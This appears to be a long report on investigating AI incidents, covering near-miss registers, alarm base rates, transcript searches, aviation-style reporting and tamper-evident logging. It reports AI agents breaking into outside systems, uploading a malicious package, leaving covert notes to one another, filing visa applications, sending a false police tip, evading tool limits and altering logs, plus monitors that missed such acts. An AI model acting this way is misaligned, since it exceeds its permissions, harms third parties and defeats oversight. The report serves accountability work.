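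Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should be present much earlier. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says that examining only the final checkpoint before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose well before then. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to take on the role itself, but its point about timing is sound. An evaluator present in May could have asked about the notes on the package server while the people involved still remembered them.

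### Box-ticking

A common objection to this paperwork is that people will fill in forms without thinking. Busy engineers copy the text from the last release, and managers sign whatever looks complete. The company then has a thick file and a false sense of security, which may be worse than having no file.

The GPT-4o update gives the objection some support. OpenAI had automated evaluations, A/B tests and expert reviews, which it believed were "all the right ingredients", but they didn't stop the model's release. A longer form would not have helped if it had no question about sycophancy. The most useful evidence was an informal impression that didn't fit any of the measurements. Boeing's missing removal record points to a different weakness, since the company required the document and workers still didn't create it.

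Grok's fixation on South Africa is evidence on the other side. xAI could trace it to a particular edit because the edit was recorded, and the record was useful regardless of how staff felt about keeping it. But these individual cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often documentation turns into a formality. Finding that out would require comparing similar AI teams with different documentation rules to see which found the causes of failures faster.

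People are probably more likely to fill in records out of habit when they have to write everything themselves. Software can automatically record the dataset's fingerprint, the settings and the run identifier. Such records can still be wrong, as Microsoft's incomplete log of changes to Copilot Studio agents was, but their accuracy doesn't depend on someone paying attention to a form. Reasons and doubts have to come from people, so it makes sense to ask for few of them and to use plain words. A question such as "What worries you about this version?" is harder to answer out of habit than a row of checkboxes.

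A company can also test its records before it needs them. Once a month, someone could pick ten odd outputs at random and try to trace each one to the model version, the training run, the dataset and the person who approved the release. If seven of the ten attempts fail to identify the dataset, the company knows that its dataset records need repair.

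## Connecting scattered records and recognising a warning

A company that can trace an odd output to its cause will do so only if someone sees a reason to. Even if every record in the caterer's case had survived, the support desk might have closed the cook's complaint as a supplier's error, because nobody there knew that an engineer had made an edit. Connecting a complaint to an edit requires shared labels in the records and a person whose job is to follow up odd reports.

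### Identifiers that join records

When a task starts, the software creates a trace identifier and sends it with every request the task makes to another system. Each system saves the identifier with its own record, so someone who later searches for it gets the model's output, the tool call and the server's response together. An agent identifier stays the same across tasks, so searching for it can bring up everything a particular agent did over several weeks.

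People who complain rarely know either label. The cook had a sack of flour and a delivery note, but the note would have shown the supplier's order number, which is also in the agent's log. If the vendor's complaint form had included a field for that number, the support desk could have used it to find the trace identifier, then the version of the instructions, then the change log entry for 24 September, which might take five minutes. If the ticket mentioned only unlabelled flour, the desk would have had to search by product and date, and probably wouldn't have bothered.

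Trace identifiers don't link records when information passes between agents outside the usual requests. If one agent leaves a note on a shared server and another reads it during a different task, their logs have different identifiers and nothing connects them. The server can connect them by saving the writer's trace identifier with each file and logging every later reader, unless many agents use one login and send no identifier of their own.

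### A register of near misses

A near-miss register is a single list where any employee can record an odd observation and any team can search for one. An entry needs a date, the system involved, any identifiers, what the person saw and what they think it means. The last two belong in separate fields. "Flour arrived without an allergen label" was still true after the pupil fell ill, whereas "supplier's data error" was a guess that led someone to close the case.

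Such a list might have helped OpenAI in July. The company acknowledges that the leaders handling the package server outage did not know what another team had seen in late May. A search for the server's name could have found that observation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company began introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

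Opening the register to all staff is risky because an entry may describe an unfixed security flaw. A company can show everyone the date, the system and a one-line description, and restrict the rest. Volume is a harder problem. If people enter hundreds of trivial observations and hear nothing back, they will stop, and the lack of new entries will make it seem that little is going wrong.

### Escalation criteria and named owners

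Escalation criteria determine which entries somebody must investigate. They work best when they refer to facts that a tired person on call can check, because people tend to misjudge how serious something is. For an agent, the criteria might include using a login nobody gave it, reaching a network it should not reach, or exchanging messages with other agents outside the intended channels. The caterer's vendor could send every allergen complaint to someone who can read the change log, regardless of who seems to be at fault.

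Clusters of similar reports are another reasonable trigger, though chance produces clusters too. If one type of complaint arrives at random about once every four weeks, the probability of three or more in a single week is roughly 0.2%, so such a week deserves attention. But a company that tracks 500 such types of complaint should expect about one such cluster every week even when nothing has changed.

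Each escalated entry needs a named owner with a deadline. Without one, three teams can read the same entry and each assume another is handling it. The owner should preferably not be the manager whose project would stop if the concern proved real. An owner who closes an entry should write down why, and what new fact would reopen it. A note such as "Closed because the hacking test explains the scanning; reopen if the server shows accounts we didn't create" would have given OpenAI's responders something specific to check.

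### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Criteria for reporting can also stop people from passing on a warning they have found and understood. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account for violating its rules on violence. The company considered telling Canadian police but decided not to, because its test for a referral was a credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, and it saw none. On 10 February 2026 the owner of the account killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards.

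Better logging would have changed little in this case, because the record existed and the right people saw it and made a deliberate decision. The ban did not stop the shooter from opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named the shooter. OpenAI later loosened its referral criteria and said it would have referred the original account under the new ones.

Police had visited the family's home several times over the shooter's mental health. Those visits and the ChatGPT conversations might have looked more alarming together than either did alone. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, and it would be unfair to judge OpenAI's decision as if its staff had known the outcome. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many write violent fiction or vent their anger without intending to hurt anyone, so a low threshold for referrals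 would send police to many harmless people.

### Base rates

The same difficulty affects any search for rare events. Suppose a company runs its agents 1,000,000 times and ten of those runs contain a precursor. A detector that catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs would produce nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

If a share *π* of runs contain a precursor, and the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the probability that an alarm is true is *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)). Here that is about 0.9%, so a reviewer will see on average 111 false alarms for every true one. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, finding nine precursors will take more than eight working weeks. After a few days, most people would expect the next alarm to be false.

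Making the detector more sensitive barely helps, because even a perfect sensitivity *s* would add only one true alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate *f* to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms.

Another option is to require two signals from the same run, such as an alarm from a security tool and one from a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. If the second detector is as good as the first and independent of it, both will flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or about eight, of the precursors. Both will also wrongly flag 0.001 × 0.001 of the other runs, or about one run. The reviewer then has about nine alarms to read instead of 1,009, but about two precursors are missed instead of one. The company can match the alarms only if both carry the run's identifier.

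| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent detectors | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Two detectors, the second repeating 30% of the first's false alarms | 8 | 300 | 2.6% |

### Why real signals are rarely independent

The bottom row of the table is probably more realistic. The two detectors are independent only if, among harmless runs, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. But a hacking test itself sets off both, because the security tool detects scanning and the text monitor detects talk of breaking in. If the second detector repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, the reviewer still has to read about 300 of them.

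Detectors can also miss the same precursors. During hacking evaluations, some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. It later tested whether its new monitors, which read reasoning traces, would have caught the incidents. They missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat them as simulated too.

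A second monitor that read the same reasoning might easily have made the same mistake. Under a strict two-signal rule, a mistake by either monitor would have suppressed the alarm, even if the other had worked.

The same assessment suggests a way to make signals less dependent. Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A company could therefore have one monitor read only the tool results and another read the reasoning. Network logs and complaints from outsiders are better still, because the agent's explanations don't affect them.

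Repeated signals can also look like independent confirmation when they share a cause. Four of the runs in Anthropic's incidents attacked the same company, but all four used the same evaluation and had the same misconfiguration. They are good evidence that the evaluation was faulty, but weaker evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. For all these reasons, it is sensible to read alarms backed by two signals first, but not to discard the rest.

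### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. The earliest dated from April. Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

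The transcripts contained plain warnings. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". The registry, PyPI, also had a record of the event, because its security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed it, including a security company's scanner. Apparently nobody connected PyPI's removal with Anthropic's transcript until the July search. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, the partner that built the evaluations, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

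Anthropic's AI-assisted search also missed a set of runs that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found these runs in August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested for an outside investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so the base rate was around one in 69 million, far lower than in the example above. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

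Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search was thorough. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four only 6% of the time, so a very poor search is unlikely, but one with an 80% chance would find all four 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. A stronger test would be to plant realistic fake incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all of 30 varied fakes, its true catch rate for incidents like them would probably be above 90%, since a search with a rate of exactly 90% would find all 30 only about 4% of the time.

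Investigators can use old records to correct an explanation as well as to discover an event. In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents looked more like operational failures than model misalignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, which was possible only because the transcripts had been saved. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

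### Visa applications and other smaller cases

The September search found no further break-ins, but it did not rule out less serious behaviour. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. The company judged these cases far less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal effect on the real world.

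Anthropic named none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but some details came from the government. A State Department official said that one of the company's test models had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The model did not hack the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

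Anthropic discovered the government cases in late September, more than four months after the first visa application. If someone had noticed that form in May and entered it in a register, the company might have prevented the 19 in August. But a single form that nobody processed would have been easy to dismiss as a faulty test, and it may have been one. The State Department also had a copy, but it had little reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it.

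A search can only cover records a company has kept, and a failed detector may leave no alarms to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models were using them without the usual safeguards against biological weapons. The setting that switched off blocking had also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so anyone counting alarms would have seen none. The raw transcripts still existed, so the company could go back to them.

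### OpenAI's continuing review

OpenAI kept searching for past incidents well after its August report on Hugging Face, and on 16 September it disclosed six more. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The number is a poor measure of the danger, because "security incident" can cover anything from a blocked request to a break-in. But a register needs criteria, because no team can give tens of thousands of entries the same attention.

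Both companies searched thoroughly only after a serious incident. A company could instead search its old records on a schedule, perhaps every three months, and again whenever it or a competitor discovers a new kind of failure. Repeat searches are worthwhile because people learn what to look for. Before July 2026, few would have thought to search transcripts for agents leaving one another notes on a package server. Reading so many transcripts is expensive, though, even when AI does most of it.

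Companies also have a reason not to look for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty in Europe to report a serious incident begins when it knows about the incident. A developer that never searches its transcripts may therefore have less to report and look safer than one that searches carefully.

### Aviation's confidential reports

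Aviation has faced a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

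The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, collects such warnings and passes them on. The FAA pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, so that people don't have to report their mistakes to their regulator. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends in a description of something that went wrong or nearly did. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send the reporter back the part of the form that identifies them. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. The anonymised report goes into a database that anyone can search.

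The FAA will usually waive the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally if they file a report within ten days and meet some other conditions. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports. A single good report can show that a problem exists, but because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often it occurs.

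Parts of this would transfer well to AI. Developers share suppliers much as airlines share airports. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so a confidential report about one misconfigured test could have warned that partner's other clients. OpenAI's disclosure in July is more direct evidence, because it led Anthropic to start searching within two days and to find three of its four incidents a day later. The earliest of those three had gone unnoticed since April.

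Aviation's incentive to report mistakes would work less well for AI. Pilots who report a mistake are protected from losing their licence, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to fear retaliation from their employer or a claim that they broke a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not protect them from either. A reporting system for AI would need legal protection against both.

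Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A pilot's report with the flight number removed could describe any of thousands of flights, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Mentioning an unreleased model, an unusual tool or a certain type of test could identify the company to any expert. Analysts could remove those details too, but another company might need them to find the same fault.

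Finally, ASRS depends on witnesses. A flight crew usually knows when it has nearly hit a mountain, but an AI agent can file a visa application without anyone seeing it. Staff at AI companies could use confidential reports to pass on what they notice, such as a tester's unease about a new version, but the companies would still need automated searches to find what no one noticed.

### Whether companies would share near misses

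Companies' behaviour in 2026 was mixed. Anthropic published its incidents, encouraged other developers to run similar searches and released the transcript of the PyPI attack. It also gave METR broad access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. METR had a narrower brief at OpenAI.

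Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board, in events that closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, although it was the kind of precursor worth sharing with other developers. Anthropic has also held back information. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that the company did not release its logs when asked, or say how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers.

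That number would be valuable for research, but publishing it could embarrass the most careful developers, because a company that looks harder will find more. Companies also have legitimate reasons for silence, such as when disclosure would reveal an unfixed flaw in someone else's system. Public pressure and government demands may get companies to disclose serious incidents, and in October the White House said that doing so was "not optional". Outsiders seldom know enough to ask about near misses, so companies will probably share few of them unless a neutral body receives the reports, removes the names and can promise not to use the reports to punish anyone.

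Public databases can't fill the gap, because they contain only what someone has published. The OECD incident monitor's entry of 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), lists three affected organisations and events from April to July. Anthropic did not disclose the January incident until eight days later.

### Reports of suspected harm

Some of the missing information could come from the people who use AI systems. Medicines regulators collect adverse event reports, in which patients and doctors describe suspected side effects without having to prove that a drug caused them. Proposals to do the same for AI would let people report a suspected harm before anyone knew what went wrong. Wei and Heim's scheme counts near misses as incidents, so a reporting system that used it could also collect cases like the flour that the cook sent back.

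Drug regulators look for products where one complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports. They often calculate a proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports about one drug that mention a certain symptom, divided by the same share for all other drugs. A software vendor could do this with versions of an agent. Suppose 6 of the 40 complaints about the caterer's agent since 24 September mention missing allergen information, compared with 9 of 600 complaints about earlier versions. The ratio is (6/40) ÷ (9/600), or 10, which is a good reason to look at what changed on 24 September.

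Six complaints are not many, and the ratio can mislead. If a newspaper reports that a pupil fell ill, kitchens will start checking labels and complaints will jump, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The ratio also rises if people stop complaining about late deliveries, because it compares these complaints with others. To find out whether the agent buys unlabelled food more often than before, the vendor would have to count all the agent's purchases, including the thousands that nobody complained about.

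## Protecting records from alteration

A record made before an incident is free of hindsight only if nobody could have rewritten it later. In the invented case, the family's lawyer could fairly ask whether the vendor had changed the wording of the cook's ticket after the pupil fell ill. If any administrator could have edited the ticket, the vendor's assurance that nobody did is weak evidence.

Several people might have a reason to edit a record. The engineer who cut the allergen line might want the change log to show a smaller change, and the vendor's managers might want to tidy the ticket once they expect a lawsuit. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed their logging system partly to guard against operators with an incentive to "rewrite history", though they cite no company that has done so. Intruders target logs to avoid getting caught, according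 to Aßmuth, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme*. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs too, and OpenAI's agents could affect some of the July 2026 records that outside investigators later relied on. Faulty software and hardware also change records.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, like the fingerprints of datasets and login tokens described earlier. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 32-byte code. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 code.

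In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash of the previous hash joined to the new record:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) || *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is the *i*th record, *h*(*i*) is the hash stored with it, *H* is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

This can be checked by hand with a toy hash function that joins the digits of the previous stored value and the new record, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the vendor's change log records that an engineer deleted 12, 5 and 20 lines on three dates, with 5 written as 05, and the chain starts from an arbitrary value of 10. The software divides 1012 by 97 and stores the remainder, 42. It then divides 4205 and stores 34, and divides 3420 and stores 25. Later, someone changes the first record from 12 to 11 to hide the deletion of the allergen line.

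| Entry | Lines deleted | Stored hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | 12, changed to 11 | 42 | 41 |
| 1 October | 05 | 34 | 31 |
| 8 October | 20 | 25 | 16 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that none of the stored hashes match, even though only one record changed. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because many different inputs give the same remainder.

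A hash chain is convincing only if its latest hash is also stored where the log's keeper can't change it. Otherwise, someone with full control of the log could replace the hashes along with the record. If an auditor received the hash 25 on 8 October, a log that now ends in 16 can't be the log that existed then.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. In their design, each entry stores only the hash of the entry before it. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final entry, because no later entry stored its hash. This gap matters because an agent's last action before someone switches it off may be the harmful one. Adding a Merkle tree made changes to the final entry detectable too.

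### Merkle trees

An investigator checking one early record against the latest hash in a simple chain also needs every later record. In a log of a million orders, that could mean disclosing the orders of hundreds of other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. Eight records produce eight hashes, then four, two and one. To prove that the third record is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the hash of the fourth record, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The investigator hashes the third record, combines the result with those three hashes one at a time, in the order given, and compares the final hash with the root.

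A proof for a log of eight records takes three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million is about 2<sup>20</sup>, so a proof for a log of a million records takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The vendor could give the family's lawyer the flour order and 20 hashes without showing anyone else's orders.

A log's keeper should also be able to prove that records have only been added to the log. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, ask that auditors be able to check today's log against the one they saw earlier. The technical specification *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven records. An auditor has saved the root hash of the first four, and the keeper has since added three more. The new root is a hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of the three new records. The auditor therefore needs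 only that combined hash to confirm that the first four records are unchanged. For a log of a million records, such a proof takes at most 21 hashes.

### Write-once storage, separate custody and deposited hashes

Hashes can reveal a change but can't restore the original. Write-once storage accepts new data but doesn't allow existing data to be edited or deleted, often until a date set by the owner. This protection depends on the product working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach point out, so it makes sense to check the hashes as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Outsiders may find it less convincing because the company still runs the storage.

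Separate custody means someone other than the agent's operator holds a copy of the records. Inside a company, this could be a team whose systems the agent's engineers can't log in to. An outside custodian, like the police who kept the Tesla's computers after the Florida crash, is better when the company may end up in court.

An outsider can be given only the latest hash, which takes up just 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the log. An auditor can keep the hash, or a timestamping service can sign it together with the time. It can later prove that the records existed in their present form by the time of the deposit, but it can't reveal earlier changes. If the vendor deposited a hash every midnight, the flour order of 01:42 would lack this protection for more than 22 hours.

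Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit the root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If an agent produces one event a second and the software deposits a root every 100 events, the gap between deposits is 100 seconds. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With the root on a public blockchain, two companies in a dispute can check the record without having agreed beforehand whom to trust. But companies that already have a contract can name an auditor in it, and the researchers accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for them.

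### Certificate Transparency

The methods already work at very large scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site. In 2011 someone used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar, the Dutch authority that issued it, had known about a break-in for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar's records were incomplete.

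Certificate authorities now submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. According to Certificate Transparency's guide, the log returns a signed receipt, which commits its operator to adding the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require receipts from at least two logs. The operator regularly signs and publishes the tree's root. Anyone can run a monitor, a program that downloads the entries and checks them against the root. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the internet company Cloudflare, counts 17.98 billion records logged from July to September, though most certificates appear twice.

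*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes an alarm that Ayer's own monitor raised on 30 June 2021. The root that the monitor calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 did not match the published one. Ayer traced the mismatch to one wrong bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The log's operator could not repair the log, because that would have meant finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash. Browsers therefore stopped relying on the log for new certificates. Web users noticed nothing, because certificates carry receipts from several logs.

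Most failures have also been accidental. Ayer counts 23 between 2016 and 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, 16 of which ended the log. One came from a security compromise, while most came from design or operating mistakes, such as issuing receipts faster than the software could add the certificates. An AI company that checks its hashes regularly should therefore expect to find bugs more often than tampering.

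Certificate Transparency has two advantages that agent logs lack. Its records are public, so outsiders can check all of them. Browsers also reject certificates without a log's receipt, which gives authorities a strong reason to log the certificates they issue. By contrast, a supplier's website will usually accept an agent's order whether or not anyone has logged it.

### Proposals for AI agents

Google's Trillian, described in *Transparent Logging*, extends the same approach to any kind of data, and *Right to History* (2026) proposes using it for the actions of AI agents. Few agent systems have anything similar. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs on a scale from no protection, through append-only logs and hash chains, to digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Only two of the approaches it surveyed made changes detectable. A draft from the Internet Engineering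 Task Force, which develops internet standards, would require tamper-evident audit records for agents, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

Protecting records from alteration adds too little delay to justify leaving them unprotected. In tests with simulated agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At that rate, logging an agent run of 500 events would take about 24 milliseconds. Preparing each blockchain deposit took around 30 milliseconds more, but software can do that in the background.

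Nian and colleagues report a longer median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for Aegis, a tool that signs and chains its records. That includes the time taken to intercept each action and check it against a set of rules, so hashing probably accounts for little of it. The total delay is still short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

### False and missing entries

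A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the records since the software wrote them, but the records may have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it recorded a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

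Logs can be incomplete without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues also ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, as released. When its model sent several tool calls in one reply, the scaffolding rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Each log looked complete, and a chain would have protected it from later changes without revealing the missing calls.

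Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example from a law firm. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails to outsiders, but the firm's mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The signature can't show which happened, and without the mail server's record nobody would notice the discrepancy.

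Zhao therefore recommends a second record that neither the agent nor its operators write. Confirming a claim that a person approved every email requires evidence that no email bypassed the records, though a single reliable exception can disprove it. Dai and colleagues tested a second record by logging what passed between the scaffolding and the model, and between the agent and its surroundings. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, people without a second record spotted 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records.

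The second record must also come from a system that an intruder on the first can't control. Once intruders control the computer that writes a log, they can add false entries, and the chain will protect those too. Records written before the break-in remain trustworthy if the operator had already deposited their hash elsewhere.

### Deleting data without breaking the log

Privacy law sometimes gives people the right to have their data erased, which seems incompatible with a log that nobody can change. If the vendor removed a record containing a pupil's medical details, the chain would fail its check just as if someone had tampered with it.

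One solution is to encrypt each record before adding it to the log and to calculate the hash chain from the encrypted text. If the vendor later destroys the encryption key and any backups of it, the record becomes unreadable but every hash still matches. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, also removes the encrypted text. It keeps a hash of the contents and the basic facts of each decision, and adds an entry recording the erasure. An investigator can then tell an authorised deletion from tampering, but can't recover the deleted contents.

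Bindschaedler and colleagues' software calculates each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so a destroyed record key can be recalculated as long as the batch key survives. A vendor that expects erasure requests might do better with a separate random key for each person, so that it can erase one pupil's details without losing a hundred other records.

Destroying an encryption key may not satisfy the law. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) argues that encrypted data still counts as pseudonymised personal data, so data protection duties still apply. It adds that a fully encrypted log is very hard to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method meets legal requirements, partly because the remaining unencrypted details, such as times and tool names, might still identify someone.

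*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for keeping too much information about erasure requests in its logs. The vendor's log entry for a deletion should therefore give the record's number, the date and the reason, but not the pupil's name.

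## How long to keep records and what it costs

Most records are probably deleted on a schedule set before anyone knew which ones would matter, rather than in response to erasure requests. How long records should be kept depends on how long people take to realise they need them.

### The delay before anyone needs a record

Let *T* be the number of days between when a record is made and when someone needs it, and let *R* be the retention window in days. A record survives long enough to be used if *T* ≤ *R*, so the share of needed records that survive is P(*T* ≤ *R*).

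The Hugging Face incident gives four values of *T*. On 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence, an agent's file on the package server (8 May) was 73 days old, a team's sighting of the message board (about 26 May) was about 55, the first administrator access (26 June) was 24 and the server outage (4 July) was 16. A 30-day window would have kept only the last two. A 90-day window would have kept all four but lost the earliest known file, from 20 April, which was 91 days old. These windows are hypothetical, since OpenAI still had evidence of all these events.

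Four dates from one incident aren't enough to set a retention policy, and delays elsewhere range from days to years. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within about two days. In August, Anthropic found a break-in from January. The lawyers in the Tesla case recovered the data five years after the crash. A company's own history can also be misleading. If it deletes everything after 30 days, it will rarely find a precursor that is 60 days old, so 30 days will seem long enough. One way around this is to keep a small share of records for several years and track how old they are when they prove useful.

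Each extra month of retention tends to save less than the one before. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, the share saved by a window of *R* days is 1 − e<sup>−*R*/60</sup>, which is 39% for 30 days, 78% for 90, 95% for 180 and 99.8% for a year. Going from 30 to 90 days triples the storage and doubles the share saved, while going from 180 days to a year doubles the storage and adds five percentage points. Very long delays are probably more common than this distribution implies, because some failures are discovered only when somebody sues or searches old transcripts.

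Records need to be kept long enough for an investigation to use the oldest one it needs. To compare the caterer's agent before and after the engineer shortened its instructions, an investigator needs prompts from before 24 September. Under its 30-day rule, the AI provider would have deleted the last of those by 24 October, nine days after the agent bought the flour.

### What AI companies keep now

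Thirty days is also the usual default at real AI companies. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models, for 30 days by default, according to *Your data*. These logs may contain prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same default for its API, and *How long do you store my data?* covers the consumer versions of Claude.

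| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; no fixed limit given |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Claude consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |

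The longer retention periods for flagged content are of limited help with accidents. Anthropic's automated systems flag chats that appear to break its usage policy, which an ordinary request, such as a school kitchen's order for cheap flour, does not. Records of an agent's accidental mistake will therefore usually be kept for only the ordinary 30 days. Even when a chat is flagged, the classifier scores can be kept five years longer than the text. Once the text is gone, an investigator could learn that something had set off the classifier but not what it was.

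Providers keep even less data from customers with zero data retention. Exceptions include images that OpenAI's scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review. For nearly everything else, the only log is one the customer keeps.

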